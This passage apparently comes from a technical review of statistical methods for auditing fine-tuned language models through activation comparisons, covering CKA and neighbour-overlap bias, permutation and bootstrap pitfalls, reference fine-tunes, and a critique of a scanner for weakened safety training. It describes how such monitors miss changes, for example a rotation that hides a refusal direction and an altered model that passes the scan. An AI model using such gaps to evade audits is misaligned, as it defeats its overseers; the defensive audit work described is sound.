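The upper bound and the error in the bad case both shrink as n^(−1/2), but the bound is larger by a factor of about √d, which is 64 at this width. If the bound were tight, doubling the width would require four times as many inputs to keep the error the same, whereas the bad case requires only twice as many. Pospisil and colleagues do not resolve this difference, but they suggest that their upper bound may be too loose.

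A short argument that is not in their paper supports them. The error in Σ₁₂ is an average of n independent terms, each built from two vectors no longer than B√d, so its Frobenius norm is at most B²d/√n on average. The nuclear norm of a d × d matrix is at most √d times its Frobenius norm. Doubling the resulting bound and dividing by d gives an error per dimension of at most 2B²√(d/n), apart from a much smaller error in the two traces. This is 18 per cent above the bad case, so √(d/n) is the right worst-case rate.

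### An estimator with adjustable bias

Pospisil and colleagues also propose an estimator that avoids most of the bias. It uses sums of even powers of the singular values, which are easy to estimate even though the sum of the singular values is not. For two different inputs i and j, the product (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ) averages exactly to the sum of the squared singular values. Longer products over more inputs give the higher even powers. No input appears twice in a product, and debiased CKA avoids its bias in the same way.

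The estimator then approximates each singular value by a polynomial in its square:

s ≈ γ₀ + γ₁s² + γ₂s⁴ + …

A polynomial with more terms follows the true curve more closely, which lowers the bias, but the higher powers are very noisy. The user sets a limit on the worst possible bias, and an optimiser chooses the coefficients that give the smallest total error within that limit. Confidence intervals include both the noise and the worst-case bias.

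In simulations with a true similarity of 0.2, the new estimator stayed close to that value even with few inputs, but with much more scatter, while the plug-in estimate was far too high. The 95 per cent intervals missed the true value in only 2.3 per cent of simulations.

Similarity was harder to estimate in recordings from mouse visual cortex. Pospisil and colleagues compared groups of 40 neurons over 400 images. When they showed the two groups different images, so that the true similarity was 0, the new estimator gave about 0 and the plug-in estimate was too high. When they compared a group with itself on repeated showings, so that the true similarity was 1, the plug-in estimate was more accurate, and the new intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. For two different groups, even 2,800 images only narrowed the similarity to between 0.25 and 0.75.

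They also took 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers and used 432,064 images to establish the true similarity. With the fewest images, the plug-in estimate was about three times too high, and the new estimator was nearly right on average.

The new estimator did worst when the true similarity was close to 1, and an audit of a light fine-tune resembles that case. The estimator's worst-case bias also grows in proportion to the width, and the tests on real data used at most 100 neurons. It works well for showing that two networks have little in common, but probably poorly for measuring a small change across 4,096 coordinates.

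### Counting shared neighbours

For each input, the auditor lists the k nearest other inputs in the old model and in the new model, then finds the share of the k that appear on both lists. The neighbour overlap is the average of this share over all inputs. In the example with three inputs and k = 1, the first two inputs keep their nearest neighbour and the third does not, so the overlap is 0.67.

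The chance level is easy to derive. If the models are unrelated, an input's k new neighbours are a random choice from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of them is on the old list with probability k/(n − 1), so that is also the expected share:

chance level = k/(n − 1)

This is 0.5 in the small example, so an overlap of 0.67 is unimpressive. For k = 10 and n = 1,000 it is 0.01, whereas unrelated activations of width 4096 would have a CKA of about 0.80. Width doesn't appear in the formula, because the calculation uses only the order of the distances. Gröger and colleagues prove the result for independent inputs without tied distances. Their calibration against shuffled inputs, described earlier for CKA, lowered the correlation with language-model capability from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for the overlap.

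Neighbour overlap depends only on the order of distances from each input, so any change that keeps this order leaves the score at exactly 1, even if every activation has shrunk by half. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter version, which gives each shared neighbour less weight the more its distance differs between the models. A setting called τ controls the strictness. At τ = 0.01, a neighbour whose distance differs by 1 per cent has a weight of 0.37, and one whose distance differs by 10 per cent has almost no weight. Agreement between vision and language models weakened as the requirement became stricter. This version still misses uniform shrinkage because it first divides all distances by a typical distance in the same model. An auditor comparing a model with its own fine-tune could omit that step to detect the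 shrinkage.

### The same change at different sample sizes

In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.95, the overlap for k = 10 is about 0.69 with 100 inputs, 0.55 with 1,000 and 0.3 with a million. This calculation treats the distances from each input as normally distributed. The change is the same in all three cases, and chance agreement explains only a small part of the fall in overlap.

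*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rest of the effect to the closer spacing of neighbours in larger samples. As inputs are added, the ten nearest neighbours of each input lie closer to it, so a smaller displacement can change which inputs are among the ten. The overlap at a fixed k therefore has no single population value that larger samples estimate more accurately.

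Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured the effect by comparing an image model's neighbours with a language model's on captioned pictures. With k = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. It stayed stable when they set k to one hundredth of the number of pictures. The overlap between two models of the same kind, such as two image models, also stayed stable at a fixed k.

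Whether a fine-tuned model would behave like those similar pairs depends on how its activations moved. Shi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap approaches 0 if the new model separates inputs that the old one places arbitrarily close together, as independent noise does in the Gaussian example. The overlap should level off above 0 if nearby inputs move in nearly the same way.

Comparing two sets of prompts therefore requires the same n and k for both. If the auditor has 250 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, the Gaussian change gives overlaps of 0.63 and 0.59, although both sets changed equally. Near-duplicates also inflate the score, because they stay each other's neighbours whatever else changes. Koepke and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their larger collections. An auditor should do the same and use only one token from each text.

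### When both models share coordinates

Harvey and colleagues include the rotation because the neurons of two networks usually come in arbitrary order. A fine-tuned model keeps the original's order, so the auditor can skip the rotation and average ‖x − y‖² directly. The table compares this mean squared displacement, computed before centring, with the other two measures in the Gaussian example. The last two columns assume 1,000 inputs, and the overlap uses k = 10.

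| What fine-tuning does | Mean squared displacement | True ρ² | Estimated ρ² | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts all activations by one vector of length 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shrinks all activations by 10% | 41 | 41 | 41 | 1 |
| Rotates all activations by 20 degrees | 494 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixes in noise, leaving a correlation of 0.95 | 410 | 410 | 49 | 0.55 |
| Replaces all activations with unrelated ones | 8,192 | 8,192 | 500 | 0.01 |

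The displacement responds to every change in the table, and its estimate is unbiased at any sample size because it fits nothing to the data. It does what an auditor would want Procrustes distance to do, and does it better, so neighbour overlap is the more useful of this section's two measures to add when the models share coordinates. Unlike the displacement, neighbour overlap shows whether each input's nearest neighbours have changed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts are disguised harmful requests, and fine-tuning moves them from among the harmless prompts to scattered places among the harmful ones. The average overlap barely falls, but the overlap for those 20 drops to nearly zero.

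Allowing a rotation hides the change being sought whenever later layers depend on a particular direction. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ along one direction, which later layers use to trigger a refusal, and that fine-tuning rotates the activations so that this difference lies along a direction those layers ignore. The model may stop refusing, yet ρ² is 0 and the overlap is 1. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) helps explain this by relating the Procrustes distance to the difference between signals decoded from two networks, with a separate readout for each. A small distance therefore suggests that a newly fitted readout could recover much the same information, but it doesn't show that the model's existing layers still do.

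Like CKA, both measures also ignore a shift common to all inputs. On harmful prompts alone, refusal training could plausibly produce exactly that.

When a rotation makes sense, as it does for separately trained models, the auditor can fit it on some inputs and measure the distance on others. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) does something similar with images of the same astronomical objects from two surveys, fitting a linear map on one set of objects and scoring neighbour agreement on another. For Procrustes, a rotation fitted on other inputs can't align the whole distribution better than the best rotation does, so the held-out distance is too large on average, while the usual estimate is too small. The true value therefore lies between the two averages, and a wide gap between the estimates means the auditor has too few inputs.

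## Noise floors, resampling tests and dependent activations

Most of the noise floors in the earlier sections come from formulas that assume Gaussian activations with equal variance in every direction. Real activations don't meet these assumptions, so an auditor has to measure the floor by splitting, shuffling or resampling the model's own activations. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are for the same Gaussian example (d = 4096, variance 1) and don't come from a published audit.

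### Comparing a model with itself

To measure a floor for an independent design, the auditor runs the original model on a set of inputs, splits the inputs at random into two halves, and computes the distance between the halves' activations. The true distance is zero, so any estimated distance is sampling error. Repeating the random split gives the floor's average and a rough estimate of its spread.

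The halves must be as large as the samples in the real comparison. Suppose the auditor compares 1,000 old activations with 1,000 new ones and measures the floor by splitting the old ones in half. For the squared distance between averages, halves of 500 have a floor of 16.4, but the real comparison has a floor of 8.2. Subtracting 16.4 would turn a true value of 5 into −3.2. To get the right floor, the auditor needs to run the original model on 2,000 inputs and split the activations into halves of 1,000.

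An auditor with access to both models can remove some of the noise as well as the floor. They divide the inputs into groups A and B, then run the original model on both groups and the fine-tuned model on B. They measure the distance between the original model's activations on A and the fine-tuned model's activations on B, and subtract the distance between the original model's activations on A and on B. Much of the sampling error is common to both distances, so it cancels. With 500 inputs per group and a shift of length 1, the subtraction reduces the standard deviation of the squared distance between averages from 0.38 to 0.13.

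It also helps to check the whole procedure on a model that hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* did this for behaviour by having each of 40 model configurations answer every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. An auditor can do the same with activations by counting how often two halves of a sample from one model appear to differ.

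### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates the noise floor by shuffling the data, so it doesn't need a formula. The auditor pools 1,000 old and 1,000 new activations from separate inputs, labels a random 1,000 of them "old" and the rest "new", and recomputes the distance. Suppose they do this 999 times and 4 of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the original one. The p-value is then (1 + 4)/(1 + 999) = 0.005.

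If fine-tuning had changed nothing, the real labels would be equivalent to another random labelling, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds for any distance, however biased, because the bias affects distances computed with the real and the shuffled labels alike.

Shuffling the old and new labels across all activations fails in a paired design. An input's old and new activations are always in different groups under the real labels, but often land in the same group under random ones. Take 500 inputs, a correlation of 0.95 between old and new values, and a shift with a squared length of 10. The real squared distance between the group averages is about 10.8, because pairing cancels most of the noise. Shuffling breaks the pairs, so the shuffled squared distances are about 16.4. The real distance is smaller than practically every shuffled one, so the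 test misses a large change.

The auditor should instead flip a coin for each input and, on heads, swap the labels of its two activations. This keeps the pairing in every shuffled data set. The shuffled distances average 0.84, and the distance with the original labels, 10.8, is far above them.

With 500 inputs, the paired test would usually detect a shift of length 0.25 in the average activation, which is 0.4 per cent of the length of a typical activation. Few fine-tunes move the average by less than that. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found informative average differences even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removes these traces, but a difference too faint to interpret can still be statistically significant. The paired test therefore detects a change after almost any fine-tune, harmless or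 not.

With the Wasserstein distance, however, the same test can have no power. If every displacement is shorter than a third of the smallest gap between old activations, the best matching still pairs each input's old and new activations, no matter which pairs have their labels swapped. Swapping the labels in a pair doesn't change the distance between the two activations, so every shuffled estimate equals the real one and the p-value is 1. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 inputs, this happens for displacements up to about 29. An auditor who swaps labels should use a statistic that depends on the direction of the displacements, such as the distance between averages or the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

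### Calibrating a similarity score

Similarity scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) call for a different kind of shuffling, which keeps the labels "old" and "new" and breaks the link between inputs. Gröger and colleagues turned this into a general calibration procedure:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired activations.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's inputs K times and compute the score each time.
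3. Sort all K + 1 scores and take the one 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ. For K = 200, this is the 191st smallest.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A perfect score stays at 1, and unrelated activations score above zero at most 5 per cent of the time. The p-value is again (1 + the number of shuffled scores that are at least s) / (K + 1).

The procedure does more than set a zero point. Take 300 inputs and a true CKA of 0.70. The raw estimate is 0.9795, and shuffled inputs give about 0.9318 with very little scatter. The calibrated score is

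(0.9795 − 0.9318)/(1 − 0.9318) = 0.70

In this example, calibration recovers the population value. This is consistent with simulations by Gröger and colleagues, in which calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA.

The simulations used 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 coordinates, with Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise. For unrelated activations, calibrated scores stayed at zero whatever the ratio of coordinates to inputs, and the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5 per cent. When a shared signal was added and then made undetectable by noise, raw scores remained around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. Thresholds settled after about 50 shuffles and scores after 100 to 200, so Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

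### Taking the best of many layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normal, the highest would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.0 for two models with two layers each. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real increase is smaller, but reporting the highest score still makes deeper models look more alike.

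Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem, as Gröger and colleagues confirmed in simulations with up to 128 layers per model. The shuffling has to include the step that selects the maximum. For each shuffle, the auditor applies the same reordering to all layers of one model, recomputes the score for every layer pair, and keeps the highest. The auditor then sets the threshold from these maxima.

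In an audit of a fine-tuned model, each layer has a counterpart in the original model, so the search covers 32 layers instead of 1,024 pairs. Even so, 32 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have an 81 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. An auditor who wants to report the layer that changed most should swap the two models' labels for the same inputs in every layer, then compare the largest real change with the largest change in each shuffled data set. If the layers' activations differ in size, the auditor should first put the changes on a common scale, for example by dividing each layer's change by its typical value under shuffling.

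### The 204 vision-language pairs

The earlier correlations between language-model capability and both CKA and neighbour overlap come from a test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. Gröger and colleagues paired 12 language models with 17 vision models and took the highest score over all layer pairs. The table lists these correlations alongside those for related measures.

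| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Layer selection may matter a lot. Debiased CKA has no width bias, yet its correlation was 0.65 until calibration also corrected for taking the best layer pair. The size of the remaining trend is uncertain. Calibrated linear CKA and calibrated debiased CKA should measure much the same thing, but their correlations were 0.45 and −0.01. On the subset of 48 pairs that Gröger and colleagues used for the Procrustes distance, the correlation for linear CKA (also called the RV coefficient) fell from 0.92 to 0.31 after calibration. The evidence that neighbour overlap keeps its trend is much more consistent, because the trend held for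 every neighbourhood size they tried.

All 204 pairs were statistically significant under both CKA and neighbour overlap, so significance did not distinguish the measures. Most pairs had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can give.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global structure. In September 2026, You and colleagues challenged this, using the same 204 pairs and the same calibration. They pointed out that CKA is global and compares numerical similarities, while neighbour overlap is local and compares only which inputs are neighbours. To separate these two differences, they built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, and measured the share of links that the two models had in common. This score also rose with capability, and its rank correlation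 with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

That correlation is partly built in, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links make up at least half of the tree. The measure is therefore less global than it sounds. The other result from You and colleagues doesn't depend on this. They applied the stricter weighting described earlier, which discounts shared neighbours or links whose lengths differ. Both scores fell at nearly the same rate, to about 6 per cent of their original values under a moderately strict setting, and the trend with capability weakened. Models apparently agree far more on which inputs are related than on how closely they are related. Shi and colleagues later ordered such criteria from weak to strong and argued that the hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind of agreement, while neighbour overlap is evidence only for a weak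 one.

### A harmless fine-tune as the yardstick

Shuffling inputs tests the null hypothesis that two models are unrelated. A fine-tuned model is related to its original, so this test would be significant for nearly every fine-tune. The swap test also rejects nearly every fine-tune, because the fine-tuned model differs from its original. Neither test shows whether a change is larger than ordinary training would produce. To judge that, the auditor needs a reference change for comparison.

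*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows why the choice of reference matters, using changes in weights instead of activations. One of its measures is the share of an update's singular values that exceed a tenth of the largest. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this share was 0.79 after instruction fine-tuning, which is unremarkable compared with 0.78 after training on Wikipedia text and 0.80 after training on code. Random noise gave 0.96, so a comparison with noise alone would look like a clear sign of structured learning.

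*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found the same problem in activations. It fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice and another on harmful advice for the same questions. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the model's internal reading for power-seeking about twice as far as replacing the correct advice with harmful advice did, although it did not make the model's behaviour less aligned. If both shifts were in the same direction, an auditor who compared the harmful fine-tune only with the original model would have overstated the effect of the harmful content by a factor of about three.

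The reference fine-tune should differ from the audited one only in the content under suspicion. It should use the same number of examples, with the same format and length, and the same learning rate and number of steps. The auditor should measure the change from each fine-tune with the same inputs, layer and estimator.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, provides a reference change without any training. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) averaged its effect over 16 models and four types of prompt. Eight-bit weights produced a drift of 1.4 per cent by CKA and 5.3 per cent by Procrustes distance, and four-bit weights produced 4.2 and 9.7 per cent. Developers often deploy eight-bit models, so an audited change smaller than the eight-bit drift would be hard to call alarming on size alone. But quantisation can't replace a matched fine-tune as a reference, because rounding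 errors spread over all the weights, while fine-tuning can concentrate its effect in a few directions.

### How many training runs

One reference fine-tune is not enough, because repeating a fine-tune with a different random seed gives a different model. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same 900 examples of calling software functions, for 29 steps each. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, to find the 10,000 strongest links between features that were active together in two layers. Their distance between two models is one minus the fraction of links found in either model that are found in both.

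The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another, so two runs of the same recipe differed by more than half the distance that a single before-and-after comparison would report. Supervised fine-tuning still produced a change clearly larger than its run-to-run variation, both here and on Llama-3.1-8B. Light reinforcement learning did not. Preference training (DPO) was borderline, with 3 of 4 runs outside the range after 12 steps, 1 of 4 after 29 and 3 of 4 after 60.

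Chen and colleagues originally reported that the DPO result grew steadily with the number of steps. They withdrew the claim after finding that they had computed the feature links for different models on different types of graphics processor. Changing the processor type alone moved the score by about as much as changing the seed.

The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be, however large the effect. If the original model were just another run of the recipe, it would be the odd one out among itself and k reruns with a probability of at most 1/(k + 1). Chen and colleagues prove that using the many pairs of runs doesn't lower this limit, so 19 reruns are needed for p = 0.05. They later made 20, all of which fell outside the range. Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. If four runs of each give distances from the original that don't overlap, p is at most 1/35.

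An auditor usually has one suspect model. They can make k reference models by fine-tuning the original on harmless data with different seeds, then check whether the suspect model moved further from the original than every reference did. If the suspect's training were another harmless run, this would happen with probability 1/(k + 1), so the auditor needs 19 references to reach p = 0.05. With four references, the smallest possible p-value is 0.2.

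A change within the run-to-run range can still be real. Suppose that each run moves the activations by a shared part, which recurs in every run, and an unrelated part of its own. Let S and R be the mean squared sizes of these parts. Then

- squared distance from the original to a run = S + R
- squared distance between two runs = 2R

A run is farther from the original than from another run only if S exceeds R. If the squared distance is 100 in both cases, S and R are both 50. Half of the squared change then recurs in every run, yet it would not stand out from the range of distances between runs. S can be estimated as the squared distance to the original minus half the squared distance between runs. This takes only two runs, though more would make the estimate steadier. It works for mean squared displacement in a paired design, but not for the link-based distance that Chen and colleagues used.

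### More prompts don't replace more runs

With R training runs, all measured on the same n inputs, the variance of an average reading is approximately

(variance between runs)/R + (variance between inputs)/n

More inputs reduce only the second term. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, two seeds differed by up to about 20 per cent of the full effect of harmful training on some internal readings, while resampling the 115 test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3 per cent. A difference of 20 per cent between two runs suggests a standard deviation of about 14 per cent per run. Combining this in quadrature with 2 per cent for the prompts gives a total of 14.3 per cent. Four times as many prompts would reduce the total to 14.2 per cent, and four times as many runs would reduce it to about 7.3 per cent. One pair of seeds gives a poor estimate of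 the standard deviation, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of retrained copies of the language model BERT, includes a method that resamples test examples and training seeds together, so that the error bar includes variation from both.

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four models to be helpful, harmless or both, and summarised the shape of the activations at each stage. With only one run per objective, swapping the objectives' labels left their test statistic unchanged, so they couldn't compute a p-value. When they repeated the early part of training for three of the models, with three seeds per objective, the objectives were indistinguishable (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998). Their claim that the objectives separate by the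 end of training relies partly on energy distances that were always positive, which is weak evidence because a plug-in energy distance can't be negative.

### Why the bootstrap misleads

The bootstrap is the most common way to put an error bar on an estimate. The auditor draws n inputs from the sample with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The bootstrap works well for an average of one number per input, such as the mean squared displacement. It fails for most distances between samples because drawing with replacement creates duplicates, so a bootstrap sample of 1,000 contains only about 632 different activations.

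In a bootstrap sample, one pair in n consists of two copies of the same activation, which brings back the bias that the diagonal-free estimators of MMD and CKA remove. The squared distance between averages already has a noise floor, and resampling adds a second floor of the same size.

| Gaussian example | True value | Estimate | Average bootstrap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between averages, no change, 1,000 inputs per model | 0 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
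| Unbiased MMD² (γ² = 8,192), no change, 1,000 inputs per model | 0 | 0 | 0.0013 |
| Debiased CKA, 300 paired inputs | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

In the first row, a 95 per cent bootstrap interval would run from about 15.6 to 17.2, which excludes both the true value and the estimate. In the last row, the estimate would be nearly perfect, but the interval would suggest that the layer had hardly changed.

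The bootstrap can also make a floor too low. Suppose an auditor draws two bootstrap samples from the same 1,000 activations and computes the Wasserstein distance between them. About 48 per cent of the activations in one sample can be paired with an exact copy in the other, at zero distance. The squared floor is then between about 4,000 and 4,300, whereas two separate samples would give 7,716 to 8,192. With this floor, an unchanged model would appear to have changed greatly.

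Subsampling avoids duplicates by drawing m of the n inputs without replacement. Each estimate has the bias of a sample of size m, so the auditor can vary m to see how the bias changes with sample size. The subsamples overlap, which reduces the spread of their estimates. For an average, this spread is √((n − m)/m) times the standard error of the full sample, so subsamples of half the inputs give the right error bar without adjustment. For other statistics, the auditor needs to know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, and m should be a small share of n.

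Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 subsamples of 160 from 250 prompts. The spread of an average across these subsamples would be 75 per cent of its true standard error. An auditor who treated the subsamples as independent and divided that spread by √64 would get an error bar about a tenth of the right size. Malhotra and colleagues warn against treating the subsamples as independent, and found that doing so greatly inflated significance in their own data.

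### Tokens from the same prompt

Every method so far assumes that the activations are independent. Tokens from one prompt share a topic, a style and much of their context, so their activations are correlated. If each of N activations belongs to a prompt with m tokens, and two tokens from the same prompt have an average correlation of ρ, an average over all of them is as precise as one over

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

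independent activations. For 500 prompts of 200 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, this is 100,000/20.9, or about 4,800.

Using more tokens from each prompt adds little. Taking 20 tokens from each of the 500 prompts is equivalent to about 3,400 independent tokens, and taking more from the same prompts cannot raise that above 5,000. Spreading 100,000 tokens over 5,000 prompts instead of 500 gives the equivalent of about 34,500 independent tokens.

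Ignoring the correlation makes the assumed floor far too low. With 100,000 independent activations per model, the squared distance between averages would have a floor of 0.08, but the actual floor here is 1.7. An auditor who subtracted 0.08 would report a change of about 1.6 when nothing had changed. The correlation can also vary by direction. It might be 0.5 along a direction that encodes the topic, and the 100,000 tokens would then count as about 1,000 independent ones.

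Resampling is safe if it treats each prompt as a unit. The auditor puts all tokens from a prompt in the same half when splitting, and swaps all their labels together when shuffling. Gröger and colleagues likewise recommend permutations that preserve groups, either by shuffling only within them or by moving them whole. An auditor who shuffles tokens individually will find far too many significant results.

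Similar prompts cause the same problem on a larger scale. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* asked each question in six paraphrases and found that correlation among the paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. By the formula, a threefold increase corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, at which 180 paraphrases count as 60 independent prompts. The study therefore resampled whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

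Auditors often generate prompts by filling in templates. With a correlation of 0.3 within each template, 500 prompts from 10 templates give about as much information as 32 independent prompts. Having few templates also limits how low the p-value can go. With five templates, there are only 16 distinct ways to swap labels by template, because swapping all five leaves the distance unchanged, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.06. If the harmful prompts use different templates from the harmless ones, adding more prompts from those templates cannot separate the effect of harmfulness from the effect of wording.

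### Coordinates with extreme values

A permutation test remains valid when some values are enormous, but its power can collapse, as it does when one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000. The heavy-tailed simulations by Gröger and colleagues don't cover this case, because every coordinate in them has the same distribution.

Extreme values can also make a split-half floor unstable. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 activations have a value of 5,000 in one coordinate and all other values are ordinary. The squared distance between the two halves' averages is about 16 if these activations land in different halves, because their effects cancel, and about 416 if they land in the same half. Each case occurs in about half of the splits, so an auditor who tries only one or two splits could get either value.

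Such outliers mostly occur at particular token positions, often the first, so the simplest remedy is to leave those positions out. If a coordinate is large at every position, the auditor can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the original model, measured on separate inputs, and use the same divisors for the fine-tuned model and every reference. This gives small coordinates more weight, which changes the distance being measured, so the auditor needs to compute a new noise floor. The auditor should fix the rule before looking at the fine-tuned model, because a rule chosen afterwards could remove the change along with the outliers.

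## Published comparisons of fine-tuned models and their sample sizes

Six published studies show how much these errors matter in practice. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tests whether a quick scan can reveal that someone has weakened a model's safety training. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* compares the drift on harmful and harmless prompts after training on reasoning problems. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) and *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measure how far activations move under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses activations to find out whether one model derives from another. Malhotra and colleagues track the shape of the activations during fine-tuning.

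Where a study doesn't give the width, the table uses the models' published specifications.

| Study | Models | Inputs | Width | Estimator | Main result | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | 14 | 16 prompt pairs per concept | 2048–4096 | Gap between harmful and harmless prompts, in standard deviations | 0.5 to 8.4 | 95% intervals with a median width of 3.4 |
| *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* | 2 | 300 harmful, 300 harmless | 2048 and 3584 | Ratio of two CKA drifts | Peaks of 2.27 and 1.50 | None |
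| Runwal and colleagues | 3 | 200 per type of text | 4096 | CKA | Lowest values 0.9993 to 0.9999 | Standard deviation of at most 0.0001 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and others | 200 | 4096 | CKA | 0.96 for derived models, 0.24 for unrelated ones | None, but they varied the sample size |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 1 | Not given | 2048 | CKA among near neighbours | 0.94 and 0.56 for two training methods | None |
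| Malhotra and colleagues | 4 | 750 in three groups | 1152–4096 | Summaries of shape | Most change comes early | Bootstrap intervals and permutation tests |

### Sixteen pairs of prompts

Messenger's scanner needs only one model. For each of three concepts, it uses 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts, such as a request to break into someone's bank account and a request to open one's own. It records the activation at the last token of each prompt and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful average to get a direction. It projects all the activations onto that direction and calculates the separation, which is the gap between the two groups divided by the standard deviation within them. The scanner does this for the layers from 40 to 80 per cent of the model's depth and keeps the largest separation. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 counts as critical.

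Messenger tested seven ordinary instruction-tuned models, two base models without safety training, and five models that others had altered to refuse less. It also ran each model on 20 harmful requests, to compare the scan with the model's behaviour.

Sixteen pairs give a very imprecise estimate. Messenger resampled the pairs 1,000 times to get 95 per cent intervals, and their median width was 3.4, nearly the whole distance from zero to the pass mark. Of the 42 intervals, one for each of 14 models on each of three concepts, 26 (62 per cent) contained the pass mark. Interval width shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing the median width to 1 would take about 180 pairs.

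For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the estimate of 8.37 lies above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to the scanner fitting the direction to the same prompts it then measures, which makes the estimate too high. This bias is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because both base models had estimates below their intervals (0.48 against 0.52 to 1.63, and 0.69 against 0.76 to 2.70). The intervals are only a rough guide whether or not Messenger refitted the direction on every resample. If so, the duplicated pairs would have added a second noise floor, which matters most when the true separation is small.

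The size of the upward bias depends on the effective dimension D. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations from the same Gaussian distribution, so that the true separation is zero. The two sample averages still differ by chance, and the scanner's direction follows that chance difference. With n independent prompts of each kind, a calculation that isn't in Messenger's paper gives

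separation from chance alone ≈ √(2D/n)

For n = 16, this is 1.1 when D = 10, 2.5 when D = 50, and 3.5 when D = 98. A model with an effective dimension of about 100 could therefore pass by chance. Similar wording within pairs lowers the floor because much of the variation cancels, and choosing the best layer raises it. The reading of 0.48 suggests a low floor in that base model, but effective dimensions vary so much that an auditor can't assume the same for the others. An auditor could measure each model's floor by swapping the labels in randomly chosen pairs and repeating the whole scan, including the choice of layer.

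The sample of 16 pairs supports the claim that instruction tuning increases the separation. The intervals for the two base models end at 1.63 and 2.70, while those for their instruction-tuned versions start at 3.64 and 4.03. But the sample is too small to rank the models that pass or to judge a model near one of the thresholds. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the estimate, and only two of the seven instruction-tuned models would pass on that basis.

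Having only 14 models is a separate limitation. When Messenger classified each model using thresholds set on the other 13, the scanner was right in 10 of 14 cases. The 95 per cent interval for that rate is about 45 to 88 per cent, and always answering "pass" would have been right in half the cases. The correlation between separation and compliance was −0.55, with an interval from about −0.83 to −0.02. These intervals are so wide that the scanner could be good or nearly useless.

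More data would not fix the scanner's most serious failure, which was to pass an altered version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that complied with 97 per cent of the harmful requests. This model had a separation of 5.45, against 5.67 for the original, and its separation was at least 4.0 at every layer from 20 to 90 per cent of the depth. With a thousand pairs of prompts, the scanner would probably pass it with more confidence. The scanner measures only whether harmful and harmless prompts produce different activations, not whether later layers turn that difference into a refusal.

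The scanner in Messenger examines three directions at a single token position, which isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion that activations from the middle layers can't reveal this kind of change. A paired comparison with the original model might well show movement in other directions, but the auditor would still need a reference change to judge that movement against.

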